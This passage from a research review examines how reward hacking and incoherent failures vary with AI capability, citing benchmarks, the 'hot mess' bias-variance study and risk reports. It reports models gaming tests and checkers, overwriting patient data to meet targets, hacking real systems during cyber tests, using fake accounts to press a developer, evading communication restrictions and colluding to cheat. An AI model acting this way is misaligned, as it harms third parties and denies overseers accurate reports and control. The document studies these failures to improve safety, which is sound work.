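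In the therapy setting, a model with 4 billion parameters resisted exploitative behaviour for the first half of training, then abruptly became more exploitative than the two smaller models in its family. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that its earlier safety training held it back at first, and that its greater ability made it more effective at exploitation once that resistance failed. This is a single model, but its early behaviour would have been a poor guide to its later behaviour.

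### Falsified records and missed targets

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested existing models instead of training their own in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. Each of 40 scenarios gives an agent a performance target that conflicts with a legal, ethical or safety rule. In one, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. Another 25 have laboratory results just above the eligibility limit. One model treated those results as data entry errors and overwrote all 25.

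Across 12 models, the share of runs with an intentional violation ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. The rate rose between earlier and later models in four product families and fell in five. It also rose with size for OpenAI's open model, from 28.8% with 20 billion parameters to 36.2% with 120 billion, but fell for Qwen3.6, from 43.8% in the 27-billion version to 28.8% in the Max version.

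This benchmark separates cheating from other failures better than a gap between test scores does. AI judges scored each run from 0 to 5, giving 3 or more for an intentional violation and less for negligent, self-corrected or safe conduct. GPT-5.5 had intentional violations in 21.2% of runs and an average score of 0.71. Those violations account for at least 0.64 of the average, so little else went wrong. Llama 4 Maverick had fewer violations, 16.2%, but a higher average of 1.68. Even if every violation scored 5, they would contribute only 0.81, so many of its other runs must have involved lesser failures. Llama therefore looks worse than GPT-5.5 when lesser failures are included, but better when only intentional violations are counted.

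Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined this dependence on the measure across up to 22 models in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. Models that scored higher on tests of knowledge tended to do better at customer service tasks (rank correlation +0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). A developer who took task success as a sign of safety would therefore have misjudged these models.

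They also found that comparisons of a few models can be unreliable. Two safety measures had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18. About a quarter of randomly chosen groups of seven had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Most claims about capability and hacking rest on a dozen models or fewer, so many apparent trends may be due to chance in which models were tested.

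### Harder tasks and harder exploits

One can keep the model fixed and vary its opportunities to hack, rather than compare different models. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this with text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. An agent playing Wordle, for example, could also browse a file system containing the secret word and source code with a planted bug. The software automatically recorded when an agent used either one.

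They made Wordle harder by cutting the number of guesses from six to two, and made two other puzzles harder in similar ways. For most of the five models and three games, hacking increased steadily with difficulty. They then kept Wordle the same and made it harder to get the secret word from the file that stored it. The prompt gave the file's location at the easiest level, while at the hardest the file was encrypted and buried among many others. Hacking decreased steadily as the exploit became harder.

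Two models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, read the file in every run when the prompt told them where it was, but never at any harder level. At the next level, they only needed to list the files in their own folder. They were well able to do this, so they probably either didn't think to look or weren't inclined to.

Training experiments also show more hacking on harder tasks. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), 60% of unmonitored training runs on an easier set of problems produced a model that hacked, compared with 100% on a harder set. The proposed explanation is that when a model often succeeds honestly, training rewards and reinforces the honest method. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) also reports more hacking on harder command-line tasks. However, it measures difficulty by how long models took, and a longer run also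 gives an agent more time to come across the exploit.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a task in which cheating can be measured exactly. The model must combine numbers to reach a target, as in the television game Countdown, and write its answer into a program. It can also edit the program that checks the answer, and it cheats if it passes the check with wrong arithmetic.

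Of eight models trained directly by reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then added a step before reinforcement learning, in which they trained models on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini. It had sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer, and about 1.2% of the solutions contained such cheating. After both steps, one model with 7 billion parameters and another with 8 billion cheated more than 96% of the time. Two smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time, but Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all, despite also having 8 billion parameters.

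Smaller models could learn to cheat if a larger share of their training examples contained cheating. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 2,000 solutions, 5% to 20% of which contained cheating, cheated about 80% of the time. Size seems to have affected how easily a model learned the exploit, but being small did not prevent a model from learning it.

Some evidence also suggests that hacking requires a minimum level of capability. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model finished training with a hacking rate of 8%, while models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families reached 45–50%. The smallest model had learned little about which answers the evaluator would accept.

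### A two-threshold hypothesis

An agent may hack when it can use an exploit but can't complete the task honestly, which could explain much of this. If so, the hacking rate would peak at intermediate capability, because a very weak agent can do neither and a very strong one doesn't need the exploit.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the hypothesis. Suppose an agent of capability c finds the exploit with probability f(c) = 1/(1 + e^(3−c)) and, independently, can do the task with probability g(c) = 1/(1 + e^(7−c)). If the agent hacks exactly when it finds the exploit and cannot do the task, the hacking rate is f(c) · (1 − g(c)). The second-to-last column replaces the 7 with a 9 to make the task harder, and the last column swaps the original 3 and 7 to make the exploit harder than the task.

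| Capability c | Finds the exploit | Can do the task | Hacking rate | Rate with a harder task | Rate if the exploit is harder than the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.2% | 12% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 50% | 2% | 49% | 50% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% | 78% | 86% | 1.4% |
| 7 | 98% | 50% | 49% | 86% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 88% | 12% | 50% | 0.2% |

The hacking rate rises as capability increases from 1 to 5 and falls from 5 to 9, so testing agents in only one of those ranges would miss the reversal. Analysing only the limit would correctly show that the rate goes to zero, but would miss the peak of 78%.

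The hypothesis fits the results of Roth and colleagues well, since harder tasks raised the rate of hacking and harder exploits lowered it. It also predicts that hacking should keep rising with capability on tasks that no honest agent can complete, because g stays at zero. ImpossibleBench consists of such tasks, which are coding problems whose tests were changed so that no correct program can pass. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by MIRI, reports that more capable models hacked more on ImpossibleBench, except for Claude models. SpecBench, where every task has a correct solution, shows the opposite trend, which would also fit the hypothesis if SpecBench's gap were a cleaner measure of hacking.

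The simple version does not explain every result. In Countdown-Code, some models gave up correct solutions and cheated instead as training went on, so being able to do the task did not stop them from hacking. Under the simple version, an agent with an easy exploit and no honest way to succeed should also hack every time. But in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B hacked only 27% of the impossible problems, and it solved 75% of the original versions. A prompt that set out how the model should behave lowered the hacking rate to 2%.

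The formula therefore needs to include willingness. Let w be the probability that an agent uses an exploit it has found when it cannot do the task, and v the probability that it does so when it can. The rate becomes

f(c) · [w · (1 − g(c)) + v · g(c)].

With w = 50% and v = 2%, the rate is 39% at capability 5 and tends to 2% as capability grows. With v = 30%, it tends to 30%. The limit depends only on v, how often an agent cheats when it has no need to, while the peak depends mostly on w, how often it cheats when stuck. Training can change both numbers, and they may also change with capability. An honest agent has low values of both and would report that it was stuck, unlike the hypothetical coding agent that deleted a failing test.

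The rate also approaches v only if the task stays the same, and people tend to give more capable agents harder work. If the task is always two units beyond the agent's capability, so that 7 becomes c + 2, the simple rate without w and v rises towards 88% without ever falling. More capable agents would then cheat less on any given task but more across all the work people give them. Neither Roth and colleagues nor Khalifa and colleagues followed a single family of models past both thresholds, so the peak remains a conjecture.

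### What recent models do

The evidence on leading models is as mixed as the experiments on smaller ones. Rogero's review for MIRI finds that hacks have become more sophisticated but that results conflict on whether more capable models hack more often. MIRI has long warned about advanced AI, so it is notable that Rogero doesn't claim a clear upward trend. The coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally do hack more often, except for GPT models. It judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up a known solution for 63% of the problems it solved on one benchmark.

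Measured rates of reward hacking vary greatly with the test. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* reports that the same four models hacked 78–100% of the tasks in one benchmark, ImpossibleBench, and at most 2% of those in another, EvilGenie. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine learning tasks, judges found hacking in 82.5% of decisions for one type of task and 16.3% for another, a classification task with no real signal to find. The simple two-threshold hypothesis would predict a high rate on that classification task.

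Inability can also make an agent look honest. In *BAITBENCH*, Kimi K2.5 produced no experimental results in 99 of 178 judged runs. Excluding runs like these raised its hacking rate to 46.8%. SpecBench, by contrast, can count an honest but limited program as a hack.

Differences in training also complicate comparisons between models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version with extra reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey does not infer a general effect of scale from such comparisons. Developers often make models more capable through reinforcement learning, so a rise in hacking from one generation to the next could come from the extra training, the extra capability or both.

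Hacking can also make it hard to measure a model's capability. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, so this model's position on a graph of hacking against capability would be uncertain on both axes.

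A lower measured rate in later models would not necessarily mean that they hack less, either. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR might become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

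## Are the failures of limited agents random or aimed at a wrong goal?

A hacking rate measures how often an agent cheats, but not whether its failures have a common aim. If an agent keeps failing in the same direction, it may be pursuing a goal that nobody intended, and greater capability will make it better at reaching that goal. An agent whose failures are random may cause accidents but is unlikely to carry out a long plan against anyone. Theory about ideal agents covers only failures caused by a wrong goal, because an agent that knows everything and always chooses optimally makes no mistakes, so any harm it does comes from its objective.

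### The hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, argued in a blog post that most work on misalignment assumes a superintelligent AI would be "supercoherent", meaning it would pursue one well-defined goal more consistently than any person or institution does. Humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they change their goals and undermine their own plans. Sohl-Dickstein called them a "hot mess" and proposed that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be.

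Sohl-Dickstein also objected to a common way of reasoning about advanced AI. People imagine that one part of a complex system, such as its intelligence, suddenly becomes infinite while the rest stays the same, and then argue in words about the consequences. The omnipotence test is an example. He thought this kind of reasoning was a great exercise, but he wanted claims that experiments could check.

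For his own experiment, he surveyed 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Some of them listed 60 machine learning models, organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the second group gave lower coherence ranks to the entities that the first group considered smarter.

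Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, and he acknowledged that a smart entity's behaviour may look incoherent only because people don't understand it. Commenters added that the list of organisations may be skewed. An organisation can become well known by being clever or by being focused, so those that are neither are left off the list, and among the rest, greater intelligence will appear to go with less coherence.

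Even if the theory is right, incoherence alone doesn't make a powerful agent safe. A person is probably less consistent than an amoeba but still kills amoebas when cleaning the kitchen. Sohl-Dickstein partly anticipated this point when he suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability times the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability grows tenfold while that fraction halves, effective capability still grows fivefold.

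### Splitting error into bias and variance

In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein restated the theory in statistical terms, and in January 2026 Hägele and colleagues, who include him, turned it into a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and variance is how much the individual answers scatter around that average:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

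Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. For a set of questions q₁, q₂ and so on, it is

Σ Variance(qᵢ) / Σ Error(qᵢ).

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its answers vary but are right on average. Statisticians usually apply this split to several models trained on different samples of data. Here the model stays fixed, and the variation comes from randomness in how it generates text and, on some tasks, from changes to the worked examples in the prompt.

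Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were leading models in the summer of 2025, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it minds being disconnected. For most tasks, they collected at least 30 answers per question. On GPQA and MMLU, they collected three answers per question with each of ten sets of worked examples.

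They found that 30 answers per question give stable figures for a whole set of questions, but not necessarily for a single question. Rare behaviour is easy to miss, since something a model does in 1% of runs has a 74% chance of not appearing in 30 runs.

### A model that fails one run in ten

The measure is easiest to understand when a run can only pass or fail, as with a software test. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and let e be the failure rate. The average score is 1 − e, which is e short of a perfect score, so the squared bias is e². The variance is e(1 − e). Together they add up to e, so error incoherence is

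e(1 − e) / e = 1 − e.

Suppose a coding agent repairs a program honestly in nine runs out of ten, but in the tenth it decides to hide the bug, deletes the test that would expose it and writes a false report. Its error incoherence is 0.9 however carefully it planned the tenth run, because the formula uses only how often the agent fails.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a different measure of consistency, (1 − 2e)², which is lowest when passes and failures are equally common. The table compares the two measures.

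| Failure rate e | Squared bias | Variance | Error incoherence | Consistency, (1 − 2e)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

An agent that fails at random half the time has an error incoherence of 0.5, well below that of the agent that deliberately sabotages one run in ten. If the randomly failing agent improves until it fails only 1% of the time, its behaviour becomes much more predictable, but its error incoherence rises to 0.99.

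With many tasks, error incoherence also depends on how the failures are spread across them. An agent that fails each of 100 tasks 10% of the time scores 0.9, while an agent that always fails the same ten tasks and never fails the others scores 0, even though their average failure rates are equal. For a given average failure rate, error incoherence is highest when the failures are spread evenly, where it equals 1 minus that rate.

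These formulas apply to the software tests. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a related split that penalises confident wrong answers more heavily, but they report similar patterns with a squared-error version.

### What the study found

The clearest result is that error incoherence was higher on questions that made models reason for longer, across all the leading models and types of task. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions. Some commenters called this trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but a higher failure rate alone doesn't explain it. On pass-or-fail tasks, failing more often lowers the highest possible incoherence score.

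Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were much more incoherent than the shorter ones but about equally accurate. This doesn't establish that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because an unsure model may both reason for longer and change its answer from run to run. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

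Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on every group of MMLU questions. The incoherence of their errors fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell more slowly on harder questions, so it made up more of the remaining error there.

Some of the decline on easy questions could come from mistakes in the answer key, which the study assumes is correct. Suppose answers are graded pass or fail and the key is wrong for two of 100 questions, so every good answer to those two counts as a failure. A model that fails each of the other 98 questions 10% of the time has an error incoherence of 0.75, while a better model that fails each of them 1% of the time has an error incoherence of 0.33. The better model's errors look more systematic only because the two faulty questions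 account for a larger share of them.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small neural networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance came to make up most of the error. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

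Variance means something different in this experiment, however, because it came from the 4,096 different starting points. The networks always produced their most probable output, so a second run from the same point would have followed the same path. The smaller networks also tended to get stuck, which limited their variance.

Averaging several answers made models more consistent, as theory predicts, because the average of E answers has about 1/E of the variance and the same bias. With a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, averaging nine answers would lower error incoherence (the share of error due to variance) from 0.9 to 0.5. This works for exam questions, but an agent can't average out an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, after taking it.

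### Criticisms and replies

The critic RobertM argued in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the study switches between a technical and an ordinary sense of "incoherent". In the ordinary sense, people are incoherent if their thoughts or actions don't fit together. By the study's formula, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost completely incoherent, although it hardly ever errs. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. One of the study's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The study did not measure whether the errors within a single run fit together, which is closer to what we need to know about a plan.

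Sohl-Dickstein replied that the high-variance model in RobertM's example would be much less worrying than a high-bias one, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ between copies of the model and change over time. The point about copies is reasonable, since copies with different goals would find it harder to work together. The point about time is weaker, because the study compares separate runs. A language model can read what it wrote earlier in a run, so it could settle on a bad goal by chance at the start and keep to it until the end.

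RobertM also thought the study assumed away deceptive schemers, which behave well during testing and pursue their own goals later. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so its errors would count as bias. That is true of a schemer that sabotages every run, but one that sabotages one run in ten scores 0.9 for incoherence, and one that behaves perfectly during testing makes no errors to measure. Randomness can also be part of the best strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit a predictable player.

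One commenter gave a better reason to treat variation in an agent's failures as a sign that it isn't pursuing a wrong goal. A capable planner with a fixed goal will usually have a best plan and should choose it every time, so its failures should repeat. If it picked a new goal for each run, it would have to remember that goal throughout the run and then lose it before the next one. Frequent variation is therefore some evidence against competent pursuit of a wrong goal, but it is weak because different prompts can supply different goals.

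RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagreed about whether errors become more incoherent as models get larger. RobertM noted that incoherence fell or stayed level with size in most experiments, including four of the five groups of MMLU questions for the Gemma 3 models. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three settings showed a clear rise. Those two were the survey and the small optimisers, so the evidence from actual language models is mixed. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with size inconsistent and consider the result about length their most robust.

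More broadly, RobertM argued that none of this tells us much about superintelligent AI. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, because trends measured in small systems have often continued in much larger ones, and he trusted them more than thought experiments. He added that AI companies train models to make fewer errors overall without really targeting the split between bias and variance. He defends measuring trends fairly well, but the trend with model size isn't yet clear enough to extrapolate.

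Another critic argued that the experiments don't show whether the inconsistency comes from the models or from the questions. A short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while longer arguments can support more of them. Long responses would then vary more whichever model wrote them, even among responses to the same question.

Later evidence suggests that consistency also depends on the model. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports repeated runs of several agents on the same 50 tasks. The outcome varied between runs on 18% of the tasks for GPT-Sol and 46% for Sonnet. These rates are only roughly comparable, because the agents had different mixes of earlier successes and failures. In a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. This is good evidence that agents differ in consistency, but it doesn't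 test whether longer reasoning makes them less consistent.

One critic also objected that error incoherence merges failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction during a long task, or fail to look for information it needed. It may also have all the relevant information in view and still make a harmful choice. The critic proposed repeating the instruction just before the decision, and then prompting the agent to seek more information. Failures that persisted after both changes would be the most likely to be caused by wrong values. The critic expected few to persist, but this is only a prediction.

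Bias also has several causes. As RobertM noted, the smaller optimisers missed their target because they weren't good enough at following the path, not because they had a different target. So we can't tell from a low or high score whether a model has a goal.

### Do values become more coherent?

Other researchers have looked for goals more directly by testing whether a model's preferences are consistent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models were less likely to prefer A to B and B to C but C to A, and the rate of such contradictions fell below 1% in the largest. Larger models' choices were also closer to those of an agent that maximises a utility function. This supports the view that models become more like ideal agents as they become more capable.

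Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, applied a harder test to some of the same outcomes. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model with coherent values should never choose an outcome less often because it has become more attractive. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed this test in 41.3% of comparisons, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in 54.1%, and Nano, the smallest model, in 25.3%. With reasoning, the figures rose to 58.6%, 74.3% and 58.2% respectively. A single reversal among the seven versions counts as a failure, so a model can fail even if it usually chooses an outcome more often as it becomes more attractive. Still, the results are evidence against coherence rising steadily with model size.

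Reliability has also improved more slowly than capability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over two years and found only small improvements in a combined score for consistency, robustness and the models' ability to predict their own failures, despite much larger gains in accuracy.

### What this means for results in the limit

The study weakens the idea that agents approach the ideal smoothly as they become more capable. Total error fell as models grew, but on the hardest questions the remaining errors did not become more consistent. People also give more capable agents longer tasks, where errors were least consistent. Someone who studied only ideal agents would have missed much of what went wrong in these experiments, because an agent that chooses optimally doesn't answer correctly in one run and make a careless mistake in the next.

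Defenders of analysis in the limit can reply that a model which usually gets the right answer is plausibly trying to get it right and sometimes failing. Its errors would then be failures of competence in Christiano's sense, and they became rarer as models got larger. The optimiser experiment also suggests that networks can learn the right objective early, at least when their training data contain no other objective.

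These results don't rule out directed failures. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers and believed that the training objective had no serious flaw for any of them. Failures can be directed when training rewards the wrong thing. If cheating counts as failure, the two Countdown-Code models that learned to cheat almost every time have an error incoherence below 0.04. The study by Hägele and colleagues also doesn't contradict the power-seeking theorems, which concern what agents do across many possible goals, not how often one agent repeats its mistakes.

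Hägele and colleagues divide bias into departures from the training objective and flaws in that objective. They worry that the flaws would dominate as capability grows, because the other sources of error shrink towards zero. Suppose a flawed proxy always contributes 0.01 to a model's error and variance contributes 0.09, so error incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 0.9. If variance then falls to 0.0001, total error drops by about 90%, but error incoherence falls to 0.01. The model's failures would go from looking mostly random to looking almost entirely directed, even though the flaw in the proxy stayed the same.

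## How serious are failures before the limit, and can they be corrected in time?

If a flaw in an AI's objective causes visible trouble while the AI is still weak, people may be able to fix it before the AI becomes strong. Theorists could then reasonably concentrate on the limit and leave early failures to engineers. This division of labour doesn't work if early failures do grave harm, or if developers pass the underlying flaws on to later systems without noticing.

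### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that most of the danger comes from having to get some things right on the first try. People can run weak systems, watch them fail and try again, but above some level of capability, a misaligned system would kill everyone, so there would be no second try. He thinks that with unlimited retries, researchers would learn within a hundred years which ideas work.

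Failures of weak systems may teach researchers less than they hope, because some problems appear only in strong systems. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that deliberately looks more aligned than it is. If this is midway through the sequence of problems that emerge on the way to superintelligence, about half of them will first appear after AIs have started deceiving the people who study them. Researchers could try to produce the later problems in a laboratory ahead of time, but they would have to guess which ones to produce, and their solutions would have to carry over to stronger systems. Yudkowsky also doubts that people can stay with weak systems, because someone else will build a stronger one.

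This is a reason to worry about very capable systems, but it doesn't justify studying only ideal ones. The first system able to kill everyone would still have finite computing power and imperfect knowledge of the world, so its capability would be intermediate. A theorem that holds only above some unknown capability level might not cover it.

The contrary view is that the period before superintelligence is the harder part. In an online debate about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, one commenter thought that a stable society of superintelligent AIs might have reasons to protect individuals, including humans, which gives theorists something to reason from. The transition comes first, and it involves shifting balances of power and much more uncertainty. The commenter added that the chance of failure per unit of time must fall quickly enough for the accumulated risk to stay small.

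Some invented numbers show why it matters how fast the risk falls. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, the probability of never having a catastrophe is about 81%, and nearly nine-tenths of the total risk falls in the first three years. If the chance in year t is instead 10%/t, it is 5% in the second year and 1% in the tenth. This yearly risk also tends to zero, but the probability of having avoided catastrophe falls to about 59% after a century and eventually tends to zero too. A proof that the yearly risk vanishes in the limit would be correct in both cases.

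### Four intrusions during tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. They also ran without the safeguards that block such activity in released products. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

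| Model | What it made of its surroundings | What it did | What stopped it in replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Called the real internet a simulation | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | A plain statement that the target was real |
| Internal research model | Ran tests and concluded that the internet was a replica | Broke into an outside system, then stopped on recognising a real company | Permission to give up without penalty |
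| Claude Opus 4.7 | Knew the target was real but assumed it was part of the test | Copied and altered a company's user data | An explicit note that access was forbidden |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took outside machines to be part of the test | Broke into an outside system after failing to quit | Not replayed |

The models were skilled enough to get into other people's systems, but they misjudged where they were or what they had permission to attack. Anthropic identified two recurring faults. The models explained away evidence that conflicted with what they were doing, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they were reckless, willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal the actions, no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no coordination with other agents.

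### Motive, judgement or both?

If a model sincerely believes that it is attacking a simulation, Christiano's definition of intent alignment would count the attack as a mistake about the world. Anthropic gave a similar account in July, but changed its view after replaying parts of the runs with altered evidence. The same method could be used to find out why the hypothetical coding agent deleted a failing test.

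Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence on its own, they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged this in about 1% of its steps. In one set of replays, stronger evidence raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. A plain statement that the target was a live machine on the public internet always stopped that plan, although in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

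Bias and recklessness are hard to separate because they can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an agent gains g by finishing its task, does harm h if the target is real, and believes with probability p that it is. If w is how much the agent cares about harm, it goes ahead when

g > w · p · h.

An agent that talks itself into lowering its estimated probability of harm from 5% to 1% acts exactly like one that keeps the estimate at 5% but cares a fifth as much about the harm. Mythos 5 did something like this when Anthropic questioned it partway through a replay. It first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less. Across many such exchanges, it withdrew its admission of possible harm 56% of the time and stopped or did less only 7% of the time.

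The replays suggest a failure of both motive and judgement. The model did not ignore the plain statement, as it would have if it had cared only about the task. But it also did not become more cautious as the evidence grew stronger, as it should have if it had merely misread the evidence. Its own recent actions also seem to have made it more likely to continue. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped it 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier.

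Opus 4.7's failure looks more like bad judgement. When Anthropic questioned it during the attack, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had permission. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often it engaged the target, but a notice forbidding access cut that rate from about 69% to 23%. However, it raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of replays, and failing to ask before attacking a real company is also reckless.

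The other two models showed some willingness to stop. The early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to end the task, but the command did not work. In replays where its instructions allowed it to give up without penalty, the internal research model always did so within four steps of losing its original target. But its decision to leave the real company alone may have been luck, since it made the same decision in only 5.5% of replays that ran for up to ten steps.

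Analysis of ideal agents would have missed much of this. An agent that knew everything would know that the internet was real, and Mythos 5 might have passed the omnipotence test here, since it mostly stopped when the facts were undeniable. The harm came from a model that had the skill to attack, false beliefs about its surroundings and too little concern about being wrong. The regret bound in the safety case for debate requires a low-stakes setting, and the incidents also show that a single configuration error can turn such a setting into a high-stakes one.

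Anthropic found no concealment in its own four cases, but a separate incident was worse in that the same model, Mythos 5, tried to deceive an outsider. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs of a UK AISI test, affecting real people and organisations. UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

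### Safe because weak

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, and Anthropic considered the risk of one from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review, done for the evaluator METR, was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples in that version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

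Limited capability is a good reason for confidence, but only while capability stays limited. Let m be the probability that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and s the probability that a model with such a goal could cause a catastrophe, so that the risk is m · s. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence shows only that m is at most 10%, but s is 0.1%. The risk is then at most 1 in 10,000. If a successor raises s to 10% and the evidence about its goals is no better, the bound rises to 1 in 100. To bring it back to 1 in 10,000, the developer would need evidence that m is at most 0.1%. A developer who has relied on limited capability therefore needs much stronger evidence of alignment just as the models become dangerous.

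A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, had already relied partly on the models' limited capability. There are signs that this reason for expecting low risk is weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. In either case, models could stop being too weak to cause a catastrophe before anyone realised.

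### Cheating that spreads between agents

A risk estimate for a single model can also be too low when many copies work together. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other OpenAI agents communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions on doing so. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) adds that groups of these agents coordinated to cheat on tasks, pressured one another and chose leaders.

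Imitation could make cheating much more common in a team of agents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of ten agents has a 2% chance of cheating on its own initiative. The chance that at least one does is about 18%. If 90% of the others then follow, the average share of agents that cheat rises from 2% to about 17%. About 82% of teams would have no cheats, while in most of the rest nearly every agent would cheat. A developer who tested agents one at a time would find the 2% rate but miss the effect of imitation. Imitation of this kind would undermine any safety argument that treats errors as independent, including one that relies on an agent rarely making enough bad decisions in one run to do serious damage.

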